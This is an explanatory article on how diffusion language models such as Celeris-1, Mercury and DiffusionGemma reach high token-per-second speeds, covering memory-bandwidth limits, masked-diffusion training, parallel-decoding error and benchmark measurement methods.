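# Celeris-1 and the Artificial Analysis speed ranking

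## How language models produce text and what their speed means

The company Celeris released the language model Celeris-1 on 24 July 2026. In August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it fastest among comparable non-reasoning models, at about 2,158 output tokens per second. On the day of the release, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second.

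Both are diffusion language models, which start from masked or random tokens and fill in or correct many positions at once. Most other language models write from left to right, one token at a time, and their maximum speed depends little on how fast a chip can calculate.

### Tokens and forward passes

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1* page equates 131,000 tokens, the most text the model can handle in one request, with about 197 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. At roughly 665 tokens to a page, a model writing 2,158 tokens per second fills a page in about a third of a second, faster than anyone can read. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens per second as the industry's target for text that keeps pace with a human reader. Higher speeds matter mostly when a person needs the finished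 text at once, or when a program needs the whole reply before it can take its next step.

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that use billions of stored numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Running the whole network once over its input is called a forward pass. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, and each pass gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-token reply therefore normally takes 500 passes, which must run one after another because each pass needs the token from the previous one.

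The model can process all the prompt's tokens together because they exist from the start. It keeps the intermediate results in the key-value cache, so later passes don't have to process the prompt again. According to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, arithmetic therefore limits the prompt phase, while memory limits the writing phase.

### The memory limit

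To write one token for one user, the chip has to bring every weight that the pass uses out of memory and into its arithmetic units. It uses each weight once, and for the next token it has to fetch them all again. Patel and Singh turn this into an upper bound:

maximum passes per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read per pass

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process any one token, which in some models are only a fraction of the total. At one byte each, 8 billion active parameters occupy 8 gigabytes. The H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from its memory, which allows about 420 passes through those parameters per second. At one token per pass, the model produces about 420 tokens per second.

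The chip's arithmetic units could support a much higher speed than its memory allows. Lian and colleagues estimate that each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations for a model with 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA lists a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern. Without that assumption the peak is half as high, which would still be enough for about 124,000 tokens per second, about 300 times the memory ceiling. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive while it writes a single reply.

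Bigger models have lower maximum speeds. Patel and Singh calculate that the H100's memory bandwidth limits a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, to 24 tokens per second. Storing the parameters at four bits each raises the limit to 96 on the same hardware.

Actual speeds fall short of the bound, partly because each pass must also read the key-value cache, which grows with the text. For Llama 3 8B, an open model with 16 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter, the cache takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 128,000. Software also adds delays. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a model of about 7 billion parameters serving one request on an H100 and found 14.8 milliseconds per token, compared with a bound of 3.9. The H100 reached only 27% of its memory ceiling, while the much slower L4 reached 81% with the same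 model. Chen traced part of the gap to the host processor, which must launch many small operations in each pass. When Chen recorded these operations once and replayed them as a unit, the H100 ran 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times. Most of the H100's shortfall remained, so 420 tokens per second is a generous estimate for ordinary software on that chip.

At one token per pass, a single H100 could reach 2,158 tokens per second only if the model's weights took up less than 1.6 gigabytes, which at one byte each means about 1.6 billion parameters. A provider can raise this speed limit by spreading a model over several chips, or by using chips that hold the weights in much faster memory next to the arithmetic units. For example, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981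 tokens per second. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of the writing phase, estimates that these gains level off for a 405-billion-parameter model at about 750 tokens per second per user with the high-bandwidth memory then in use, and at 1,500 to 2,800 with faster kinds. It estimates that speeds of 10,000 and above would require smaller models, shorter contexts or more tokens written in parallel.

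### More tokens per pass

The speed of writing is the product of two factors:

decode speed = forward passes per second × tokens finalised per pass

Memory bandwidth and model size limit the first factor. The second factor is exactly one for plain autoregressive generation, but the hardware doesn't require it to be one.

Speculative decoding gets more tokens from each pass of an autoregressive model. A small, fast drafter guesses the next several tokens, typically eight. The large model then computes its own prediction at every position in a single pass, and the software keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. Checking eight tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip has to fetch the weights either way and has spare computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the method yields 3 to 6 tokens per pass with a draft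 of eight. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns because a drafter that writes left to right needs time for every guess, and one that guesses in parallel makes more mistakes towards the end of the draft. The yield also depends on the text, since some passages are easier to guess than others, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* calls for a varied set of prompts.

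A diffusion language model drafts a whole stretch of text and refines it over several passes, called denoising steps, whereas speculative decoding has one model guess and another check. The software company Red Hat compares diffusion to a game of fill-in-the-blank. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining an autoregressive model, works on blocks of 256 tokens and needs about 12 denoising steps for each block. On one H100, a step took 13.56 milliseconds, or about 74 steps per second. Each step finalised 19.74 tokens on average, giving a speed of 1,456 tokens per second, compared with 204 for autoregressive generation and 303 for speculative decoding.

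These figures also show that each diffusion pass takes longer. At 204 tokens per second, an autoregressive pass takes about 4.9 milliseconds. The diffusion pass took nearly three times as long, so producing twenty times as many tokens per pass made the model only seven times as fast. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar result for a speech model. That model finalised 13 tokens per pass and reached up to 1,872 tokens per second. This was less than five times the speed of the faster of two autoregressive models with slightly fewer active parameters, which reached 394 tokens per second. Diffusion alone does not guarantee speed. Another diffusion model in that comparison finalised only 0.37 tokens per pass, so it needed almost three passes for each token, more than an autoregressive model would.

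Tokens per pass is convenient for researchers because it does not depend on the chip, but it can overstate the speed of a model whose passes require unusually large amounts of computation. *dLoop* (2026), whose design sends the text through some layers more than once, corrects for this by counting a step that repeats 6 of the network's 32 layers as 1.188 passes. Multiplying a published tokens-per-pass figure by passes per second also may not give exactly the published tokens per second. *One Block Ahead* (2026) includes the pass over the prompt in its count of passes but excludes the time for that pass from its tokens per second.

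Celeris has not disclosed the size of Celeris-1, and measuring its speed from outside gives only the product of passes per second and tokens per pass. A speed of 2,158 tokens per second could come from about 108 passes per second at 20 tokens each, or about 216 at 10 tokens each.

### How a speed test measures a reply

Outside testers cannot count passes, so they send a request to an endpoint (one company's online service for one model) and time the tokens that come back. The result depends on the model, but also on the company's chips and software, the number of other customers and the distance to the server.

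Time to first token is the number of seconds between sending the request and receiving the first token of the reply. It covers the trip across the network, any wait in a queue and the processing of the prompt. Decode speed is the number of output tokens per second counted only after that first token has arrived. End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token, and full-request speed is the number of output tokens divided by the end-to-end time. Lian and colleagues connect these quantities in a formula that amounts to the following:

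end-to-end time = time to first token + (output tokens ÷ decode speed)

The initial wait accounts for nearly all of the time a very short reply takes. Its share shrinks as replies get longer, and for very long replies full-request speed approaches decode speed.

The two speeds can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, model A decodes 2,000 tokens per second but takes 0.9 seconds to deliver its first token, while model B decodes 500 tokens per second and delivers its first token after 0.3 seconds.

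| Length of reply | End-to-end time, A | End-to-end time, B | Full-request speed, A | Full-request speed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 200 tokens/s | 286 tokens/s |
| 400 tokens | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 364 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.9 s | 4.3 s | 1,053 tokens/s | 465 tokens/s |

Model A decodes four times as fast but finishes the 200-token reply later. It finishes sooner only when the reply is longer than 400 tokens, and even at 2,000 tokens its full-request speed is only slightly more than half its decode speed.

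The choice of measure matters for Celeris-1 because Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines output speed as tokens per second after the first piece of the reply has arrived. This is decode speed, and the August figure of 2,158 measures it. On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis redefined output speed as full-request speed, so figures from before and after that date can differ widely even if the endpoint has not changed.

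A reasoning model writes out intermediate thinking before its answer, while a non-reasoning model such as Celeris-1 answers directly. The thinking consists of ordinary tokens, which take time to write, so a reasoning model can have a high decode speed and still keep its user waiting. In the Cerebras test that VentureBeat reported, Kimi K2.6 answered a request of 10,000 input tokens in 5.6 seconds. At 981 tokens per second, the 500-token answer took only about half a second to write; prompt processing and reasoning took up most of the rest. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the time to the first answer token, which includes any thinking. The models in the August ranking were "comparable" in the sense that Artificial Analysis compares non-reasoning models only with one another and, for proprietary models like Celeris-1, only within a price range.

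### One reply and a whole server

All these measures describe the speed that one customer sees. A server's total output can be far larger because of batching, in which a chip that has fetched a weight from memory uses it for many customers' tokens before fetching the next. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Lian and colleagues estimate that memory limits a single session to about 145 tokens per second, while arithmetic limits the whole chip to on the order of 10,000. Batching lets an operator approach the higher figure, but it doesn't make any single reply faster.

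In their own measurements, eight chips serving a 32-billion-parameter model to 128 simultaneous sessions with very long prompts produced 5,130 tokens per second in total. That is more than twice the August figure for Celeris-1, but only about 40 tokens per second for each session. An operator has to choose between total speed and speed per session, because larger batches lower the cost per token but make each reply slower. Artificial Analysis therefore forbids providers to run its test requests in smaller batches than those of ordinary customers.

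Diffusion models use the same spare arithmetic capacity as batching. A pass over 256 positions for one user already does much of the work that an autoregressive server would spread over many users. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes text diffusion as a shift from a memory limit towards an arithmetic limit. Their speed advantage over autoregressive models should therefore be greatest on a lightly loaded server and shrink as more requests arrive at once.

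## Up to 2025: diffusion language models move from research to a commercial product

Diffusion became a leading way to generate images before it worked well for text. To train an image model, researchers add noise to pictures and adjust a neural network until it can remove the noise. The trained network can start from pure noise and turn it into a new picture through many small corrections. The method doesn't transfer directly to text because it relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly darker, and tokens can't be changed by small amounts.

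In 2021, Austin, Johnson and colleagues defined noise on the tokens themselves in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*. At each step of the corruption, every token had a set probability of staying the same or changing into another token. It could change into a random token, a similar one, or a special mask token that never changes back. According to the review *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), the similarity-based versions proved harder to tune and less stable than masking. Most diffusion language models now use masks, as Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) note in *ParallelBench*.

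### Training with masks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used a simple form of the method to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, the software draws a number t at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask with probability t, independently of the others. At a t of 0.1 most of the text stays visible, and at 0.9 only scattered words remain. The network reads the damaged text and gives, for every masked position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas an autoregressive model uses only what comes before. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

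Loss(θ) = −E [ (1/t) × Σᵢ 1[xₜⁱ = M] × log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ]

- θ stands for the network's weights.
- x₀ is the original text of L tokens, and x₀ⁱ is the token at position i.
- t is the masking rate, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
- xₜ is the text after masking at rate t, and xₜⁱ is what it holds at position i.
- M is the mask token.
- 1[xₜⁱ = M] equals 1 if position i holds a mask and 0 if it doesn't, so only masked positions count.
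- p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct token at position i after reading the masked text.
- Σᵢ adds up the positions from 1 to L.
- E is the average over training texts, masking rates and random placements of the masks.

A text of L tokens masked at rate t has about t × L masks, so without the factor 1/t the heavily masked texts would dominate the loss. Suppose a text has eight tokens, t is 0.25 and two tokens are masked. If the network gives the two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, their negative base-2 logarithms add up to 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Dividing by t gives 12 bits, an estimate for all eight tokens.

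The factor also has a theoretical basis, because it makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to real text, the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly. *Trion-1* (2026), which applies the same objective to language and proteins, derives the factor from a more general one. If a share α of the tokens remains visible at time t, the general factor is the rate at which α falls, divided by 1 − α. When α is 1 − t, that rate is 1 and the factor is 1/t.

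The weight seems to matter less in practice than it should in theory. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared the weighted loss with an unweighted one in one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The unweighted version improved faster and stayed close throughout, but the weighted version finished ahead on both benchmarks.

Older masked language models, such as Google's BERT, used a fixed masking rate and were trained mainly to analyse text. LLaDA's masking rate is random, so its training covers every stage from a nearly complete text to a row of masks, which lets it write a reply from nothing. To teach it to answer requests, Nie and colleagues then trained it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses.

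### Writing with masks

To write a reply, the operator chooses its maximum length, L tokens, and a number of denoising steps, N. The software then runs this loop:

1. Put L masks after the prompt and set t to 1.
2. Run one forward pass. For every mask, take the most probable token and record its probability as the model's confidence.
3. Set s to t − 1/N. Turn a fraction s/t of the new predictions, those with the lowest confidence, back into masks and keep the rest.
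4. Set t to s and return to step 2, stopping when t reaches 0.

With eight masks and four steps, the first pass predicts eight tokens, and the software keeps two and turns the other three quarters back into masks. The second pass predicts the remaining six tokens, and the software keeps two and remasks the other two thirds. The third and fourth passes add two tokens each. With L masks and N steps, each pass finalises L/N tokens.

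In this scheme a finalised token never changes, even if later tokens make it look wrong. Models that start from random tokens instead of masks can revise their earlier choices.

The theory behind the training calls for remasking tokens at random. Nie and colleagues found that choosing them by confidence could work much better or much worse. They tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 512 positions and 256 steps. Before instruction training, LLaDA solved 52.3% of the problems with random remasking and 64.7% with the confidence rule. After instruction training, the confidence rule cut its score from 72.0% to 12.9%. The instruction data had padded short replies with end-of-text tokens, and the model produced far too many of them when it kept its most confident predictions first. To fix this, they divided the reply into blocks of 32 tokens and had the model complete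 the blocks from left to right. This introduced some of the left-to-right order of an autoregressive model and raised the score to 73.8%.

Because LLaDA reads in both directions, each new token can alter its intermediate results at every other position. The model therefore can't use a key-value cache and has to process the whole text again on every pass. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists this as the main drawback of masked diffusion, alongside its advantage of predicting text better than other kinds of discrete diffusion. At two tokens per pass, LLaDA needed half as many passes as an autoregressive model, but each pass took far more computation.

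### Tokens chosen without seeing one another

A diffusion model has to finalise many tokens per pass to be fast, and this introduces an error that better training can't remove. Suppose a sentence ends with two masks, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to fill them. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each at the second. If the software draws both tokens from the same pass, it draws them independently:

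| First token | Second token | True probability | Probability when drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los | Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New | Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los | York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the results are mismatched pairs, even though the network's prediction for each position was exactly right. Two passes solve the problem, because once the text contains "New", the second pass gives "York" a probability of one. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which a model that fills both gaps in "1 + _ = _" at once may write "1 + 2 = 5".

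Always taking the most probable token doesn't remove the error. If "New York" has a probability of 40%, and "Mexico City" and "Kansas City" have 30% each, the most probable first token is "New", at 40%, and the most probable second token is "City", at 60%. Together they make "New City", which Kang and colleagues use as their example of a wrong combination.

The error is smaller when the context makes the tokens more predictable. If "New York" had a probability of 95% and "Los Angeles" 5%, drawing each word independently would produce a mismatched pair only 9.5% of the time, and taking the most probable tokens would always produce "New York". A model can therefore generate more tokens per pass in predictable passages.

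### Fewer steps and more errors

Kang and colleagues proved that the smallest achievable error can only rise or stay the same as the number of steps falls. Suppose the model writes a text in several steps and finalises one group of tokens in each. The true probability of the text is a product with one factor per step, the joint probability of that group given the prompt and everything already written. The model replaces each joint probability with the product of the tokens' separate probabilities. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's gives the error that remains when the network is perfect:

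smallest error = Σ over steps [ (Σ over tokens in the group: H(token | earlier text)) − H(whole group | earlier text) ]

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and "earlier text" includes the prompt. The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A step adds no error if the tokens in its group are independent of one another given the earlier text. In the example with New York and Los Angeles, each token has one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, so writing both in one step adds an error of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If every group contains a single token, the two terms for each step are equal and the error is zero.

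If the model splits one group into parts A and B and writes A first, it can use A to predict each token in B. The smallest possible error then falls by the total of the information A carries about each token in B. That total is never negative, so an extra step can't raise the smallest possible error. This error is largest when the model writes the whole text in one step, and it falls to zero when the model writes one token per step.

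How steep the trade is depends on the task. Kang and colleagues worked out the case of putting a list into random order, where every item must appear exactly once. Their formulas give these values for a list of six items and a perfect network:

| Steps | Tokens per step | Chance of a valid list | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | 3.0 bits |
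| 1 | 6 | 1.5% | 6.0 bits |

Writing even two tokens per step introduces errors into most of the lists, and for longer lists the chance of success approaches zero. By contrast, a perfect network can copy a list in one step without error, because the prompt determines every token.

An obvious remedy is to finalise only tokens whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so that the number per pass adapts to the text. This works for shuffling, because no item has a confidence above one half while several remain, so a higher threshold forces the model to write one token at a time. It fails when tokens can each have high confidence without fitting together, as in replacing one randomly chosen item in a list of ten. Each position then has a 90% probability of staying the same, and with a threshold of 80% the model finalises all ten unchanged in one pass and never makes the replacement. Kang and colleagues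 fine-tuned a later version of LLaDA on both tasks, and the results followed their formulas.

*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) derives its training loss by letting the number of generation steps grow without limit, so that two tokens practically never appear in the same step. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still write badly when its operator cuts the number of steps.

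### From small experiments to LLaDA

For several years diffusion models lagged behind autoregressive ones even when speed didn't matter. Researchers compared them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each position, so lower is better. On a standard collection of a billion words, the masked model of Austin and colleagues had a perplexity of at most 76.9, while autoregressive models reached about 22. Diffusion models' figures are upper bounds because their loss is only a bound on the true value.

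Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, trained the network on a new task, estimating how much more or less probable a text would become if one token changed. A new loss function keeps these probability ratios positive. Their model, SEDD, reduced perplexity by 25% to 75% compared with earlier diffusion models, reaching 32.8 on the billion-word collection. It also outperformed GPT-2, OpenAI's autoregressive model from 2019, on several prediction tests. SEDD could match the quality of GPT-2's text with 32 times fewer network evaluations, but only when GPT-2 wrote without the usual adjustments that make its output more coherent.

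Sahoo and colleagues returned to plain masking and showed that it had been underrated. They reduced the loss to a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses, which LLaDA also uses. With the same amount of training data as SEDD, their model reached a perplexity of 27.0, compared with 22.3 for an autoregressive model of the same size. With ten times as much data, the two models reached 23.0 and 20.9. Most of the gain came from engineering. They also trained a model with a loss mathematically equivalent to that of Austin and colleagues, and it already reached 28.5 with a modern network, a larger vocabulary and more careful numerical methods.

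These models were still slow. Sahoo and colleagues' model took 89 seconds to generate a 2,048-token text on a 3090, a consumer graphics card, or about 23 tokens per second. This was more than 25 times as fast as an earlier diffusion model that also wrote in blocks.

With LLaDA, released in February 2025, Nie and colleagues tested whether diffusion would work at the size of a useful chatbot. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and compared it with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. Before instruction training, LLaDA scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.4% for LLaMA3. It was well ahead on the math test GSM8K, at 70.7% to 53.1%, but behind on the programming test MBPP, at 38.2% to 47.4%. After instruction training it trailed on most tests, and by 23 percentage points on MBPP. Nie and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA3's additional reinforcement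 learning, which LLaDA had not received. Differences in the training data make it hard to attribute any single score to diffusion, but the results showed that a language model could acquire broad abilities without generating text from left to right.

One experiment showed an advantage of reading in both directions. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, LLaDA produced the next line correctly 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% of the next lines right but only 34.3% of the previous lines.

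LLaDA demonstrated the quality of diffusion language models but not their speed. Nie and colleagues made no system-level optimisations and often used one pass for every two tokens. By December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled the design to 100 billion parameters.

### Mercury Coder

Mercury, from Inception Labs, was the first commercial diffusion language model, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). Its first versions were two programming models, Mercury Coder Mini and the larger Mercury Coder Small. In *Mercury*, Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) say the models extend the SEDD method and were trained on trillions of tokens. The paper's co-authors include Stefano Ermon, who also co-authored SEDD, and Volodymyr Kuleshov, who worked on the simplified masking loss.

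Artificial Analysis measured Mini at 1,109 tokens per second and Small at 737, both on H100 chips. It used programming prompts of about 1,000 tokens, asked for replies of similar length, and timed them from the first token to the last, so these are decode speeds. At 1,109 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply takes 0.9 seconds after its first token arrives. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's faster models at the time, ran at 61 tokens per second and would take 16 seconds for the same reply. Khanna and colleagues note that only custom chips had previously exceeded 1,000 tokens per second.

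Their quality scores, in per cent, come from six programming tests:

| Model | Tokens/s | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPlus | MultiPL-E | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | 1,109 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 17.0 | 42.0 |
| Mercury Coder Small | 737 | 90.0 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 25.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 195 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 9.0 | 41.4 |
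| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 201 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 18.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 31.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 90.2 | 81.2 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The scores support the claim that the Mercury models matched the small, fast models of early 2025. They did less well on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. Small scored 25% on it, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%. Khanna and colleagues also write that Mini outperforms all open-weight models, but in their own results Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B tied it on HumanEval and beat it on MBPP, EvalPlus and MultiPL-E. Both Mercury models did well at filling gaps in existing code, a task that suits a model able to read in both directions. Small averaged 84.8% on this task, compared with 82.5% for Codestral, the best autoregressive model tested.

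These tests may not show how much quality the models lost in exchange for speed. Kang and colleagues argue that standard mathematics and programming benchmarks can hide the errors that parallel writing causes. They built a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people and autoregressive models, and found that diffusion models could perform much worse on them when finalising several tokens at once. They also found that existing methods were poor at adjusting the number of tokens per pass to task difficulty.

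The speeds also do not isolate the effect of diffusion. Inception Labs used its own serving software, with custom low-level code for parallel generation, and Khanna and colleagues give no parameter counts. Artificial Analysis measured each autoregressive model by its median speed across the cloud providers that offered it. The comparison shows the speeds customers received, but a better-tuned autoregressive service could have narrowed the gap.

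A faster decoder also helped less when the requests were short. On Copilot Arena, a platform where programmers choose between suggestions from different models, Mini had the lowest average delay at 0.25 seconds, but Codestral took only 0.31 seconds, even though Mini had been more than six times as fast in the Artificial Analysis test. This is probably because code suggestions are short, so the wait before the first token makes up most of the delay. Programmers' votes put Mini in a tie for second place on quality.

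### Gemini Diffusion

Google presented an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, at its developer conference in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page lists a sampling speed of 1,479 tokens per second "excluding overhead" and an overhead of 0.84 seconds. If each request incurs that overhead once, a 1,000-token reply takes about 1.5 seconds, or about 660 tokens per second overall. A 200-token reply would average about 205 tokens per second.

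Other figures from the same week varied widely. The Decoder quoted Brendan O'Donoghue, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that the model could reach 2,000 tokens per second on programming tasks. The programmer Simon Willison tried the demo and reported on his blog that it ran at 857 tokens per second while building a simulated chat application (Willison, 2025). Code contains many predictable passages, which may explain why the highest figure came from programming.

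Google's 1,479 also isn't directly comparable with Mercury Coder's 1,109. Google measured its own model and averaged the speed over its own tests, whereas Artificial Analysis timed Inception's public service with a fixed kind of request.

Gemini Diffusion performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, on short programming tasks. It scored 89.6% on HumanEval, against 90.2% for Flash-Lite, and 76.0% on MBPP, against 75.8%. It was weaker on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems (22.9% against 28.5%). The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (40.4% against 56.5%), and on a multilingual knowledge test (69.1% against 79.0%).

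## January to June 2026: diffusion models pass a thousand tokens per second

Mercury Coder Mini had passed 1,000 tokens per second in 2025, but it was a small programming model that answered without reasoning first. In February 2026 its maker launched a general-purpose diffusion model that could reason at about the same speed. In June Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an open model that exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on a single chip. Its technical report is the most detailed public account of how a diffusion model reaches that speed.

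### Mercury 2

Inception announced Mercury 2 on 24 February 2026. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, gave the model's speed as 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon writes that the model produces many tokens at once and converges "over a small number of steps". It can take in 128,000 tokens, and customers can adjust how much it reasons. Inception has not disclosed the model's size.

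Outside measurements at first agreed with the company's figure. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which ranks 87 models using data from Artificial Analysis, put Mercury 2 first on 7 June at 1,075 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was second at 358.

Mercury 2 was the first commercial diffusion model with reasoning, and these speeds include both its reasoning and answer tokens. Diffusion shortens the reasoning stage but doesn't remove it, because the answer depends on the finished reasoning. In Google DeepMind's tests, Mercury 2 generated an average of 3,882 tokens per question at high reasoning effort and 1,222 at medium effort. At 1,009 tokens per second, the extra 2,660 tokens take about 2.6 seconds. If the answers are equally long, all of that extra time comes before the first answer token.

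The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* gives Inception's own figures for the total wait: 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* page listed 3.64 seconds to the first answer token, compared with a median of 9.20 for similarly priced models.

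The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains a much lower estimate of Mercury 2's speed. In July, Google DeepMind sent it test questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Since OpenRouter reports only the total time of each request, the researchers fitted this equation to the results:

total time = a × new prompt tokens + b × output tokens + c

Here a is the time to process one prompt token, b is the time to write one output token, and c covers fixed delays such as the network. The writing speed, 1/b, averaged 600 tokens per second at high effort and 547 at medium effort across seven tests. A few runs somewhat inflated these averages, because the model got stuck in its reasoning and produced 50,000 tokens at extremely high speed without answering. Artificial Analysis listed about 987 tokens per second in the same month. Different hardware,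 serving software or prompts could each explain part of the gap.

### Writing in blocks of 256 tokens

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The team started with the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model. Training DiffusionGemma from them took less than 10% of the tokens used to train Gemma 4 26B A4B.

Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 128 small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token. DiffusionGemma keeps this network almost unchanged and runs it in two ways. When it reads finished text, each token can use only the tokens before it, as in an autoregressive model. When it writes, each token in the current block can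 use all the others in that block.

A reply begins with one pass over the prompt, which fills the key-value cache. The software then repeats these steps:

1. Fill a block with 256 random tokens.
2. Run a forward pass over the block, using the cache for all earlier text.
3. Draw a candidate token for every position. Keep the candidates the network is most sure of and replace the others with new random tokens.
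4. Return to step 2 until the predictions settle, or until the block has gone through 48 denoising steps.
5. Take the most probable token at each position as the finished text. Run one more pass over it in reading mode, add the results to the cache and start the next block.

Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma can use a cache, because earlier text never depends on later blocks and its stored results stay valid. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), written by the developers of that widely used serving program, adds that the cache has the same form as an autoregressive model's. vLLM can therefore process a prompt opening once and reuse the stored results for every request that shares it.

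DiffusionGemma can change any token in a block until the last step, after which the block is fixed. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, with reasoning switched off, to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the working. Gemma 4 wrote −1 and had to correct the answer after the calculation. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the correct −25 as it filled in the working later in the block, which took five steps in total.

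### Choosing how many tokens to keep

The rule in step 3 largely determines the speed. For each position, the software calculates the entropy of the network's prediction, which is close to zero when one token is almost certain. It accepts tokens in order from lowest entropy to highest, as long as the entropies of all the accepted tokens except the last add up to at most 0.1. If the five lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, it accepts four tokens, because the first three entropies add up to 0.07, which allows a fourth token, and the first four add up to 0.12, which rules out a fifth. The rule always accepts at least one token.

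This rule limits the error from choosing tokens independently, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. The group's entropy is at least that of its most uncertain token, so the error can't exceed the sum of the other tokens' entropies, which the rule keeps at or below 0.1.

A plain confidence threshold provides no such limit. In Kang and colleagues' list-replacement task, the 90% predictions all passed the threshold, but each has an entropy above 0.3, so the entropy rule would accept only one of them per step. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's probabilities, and the software deliberately exaggerates them by sharpening the predictions more and more as the steps go on. This lowers their entropy, so the rule accepts more tokens.

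Replacing the rejected tokens with random ones would discard most of the information the network had computed about those positions, so each pass also receives the previous pass's predictions as a weighted average of all the candidate tokens. This technique, called self-conditioning, needed only 7.8 million new parameters.

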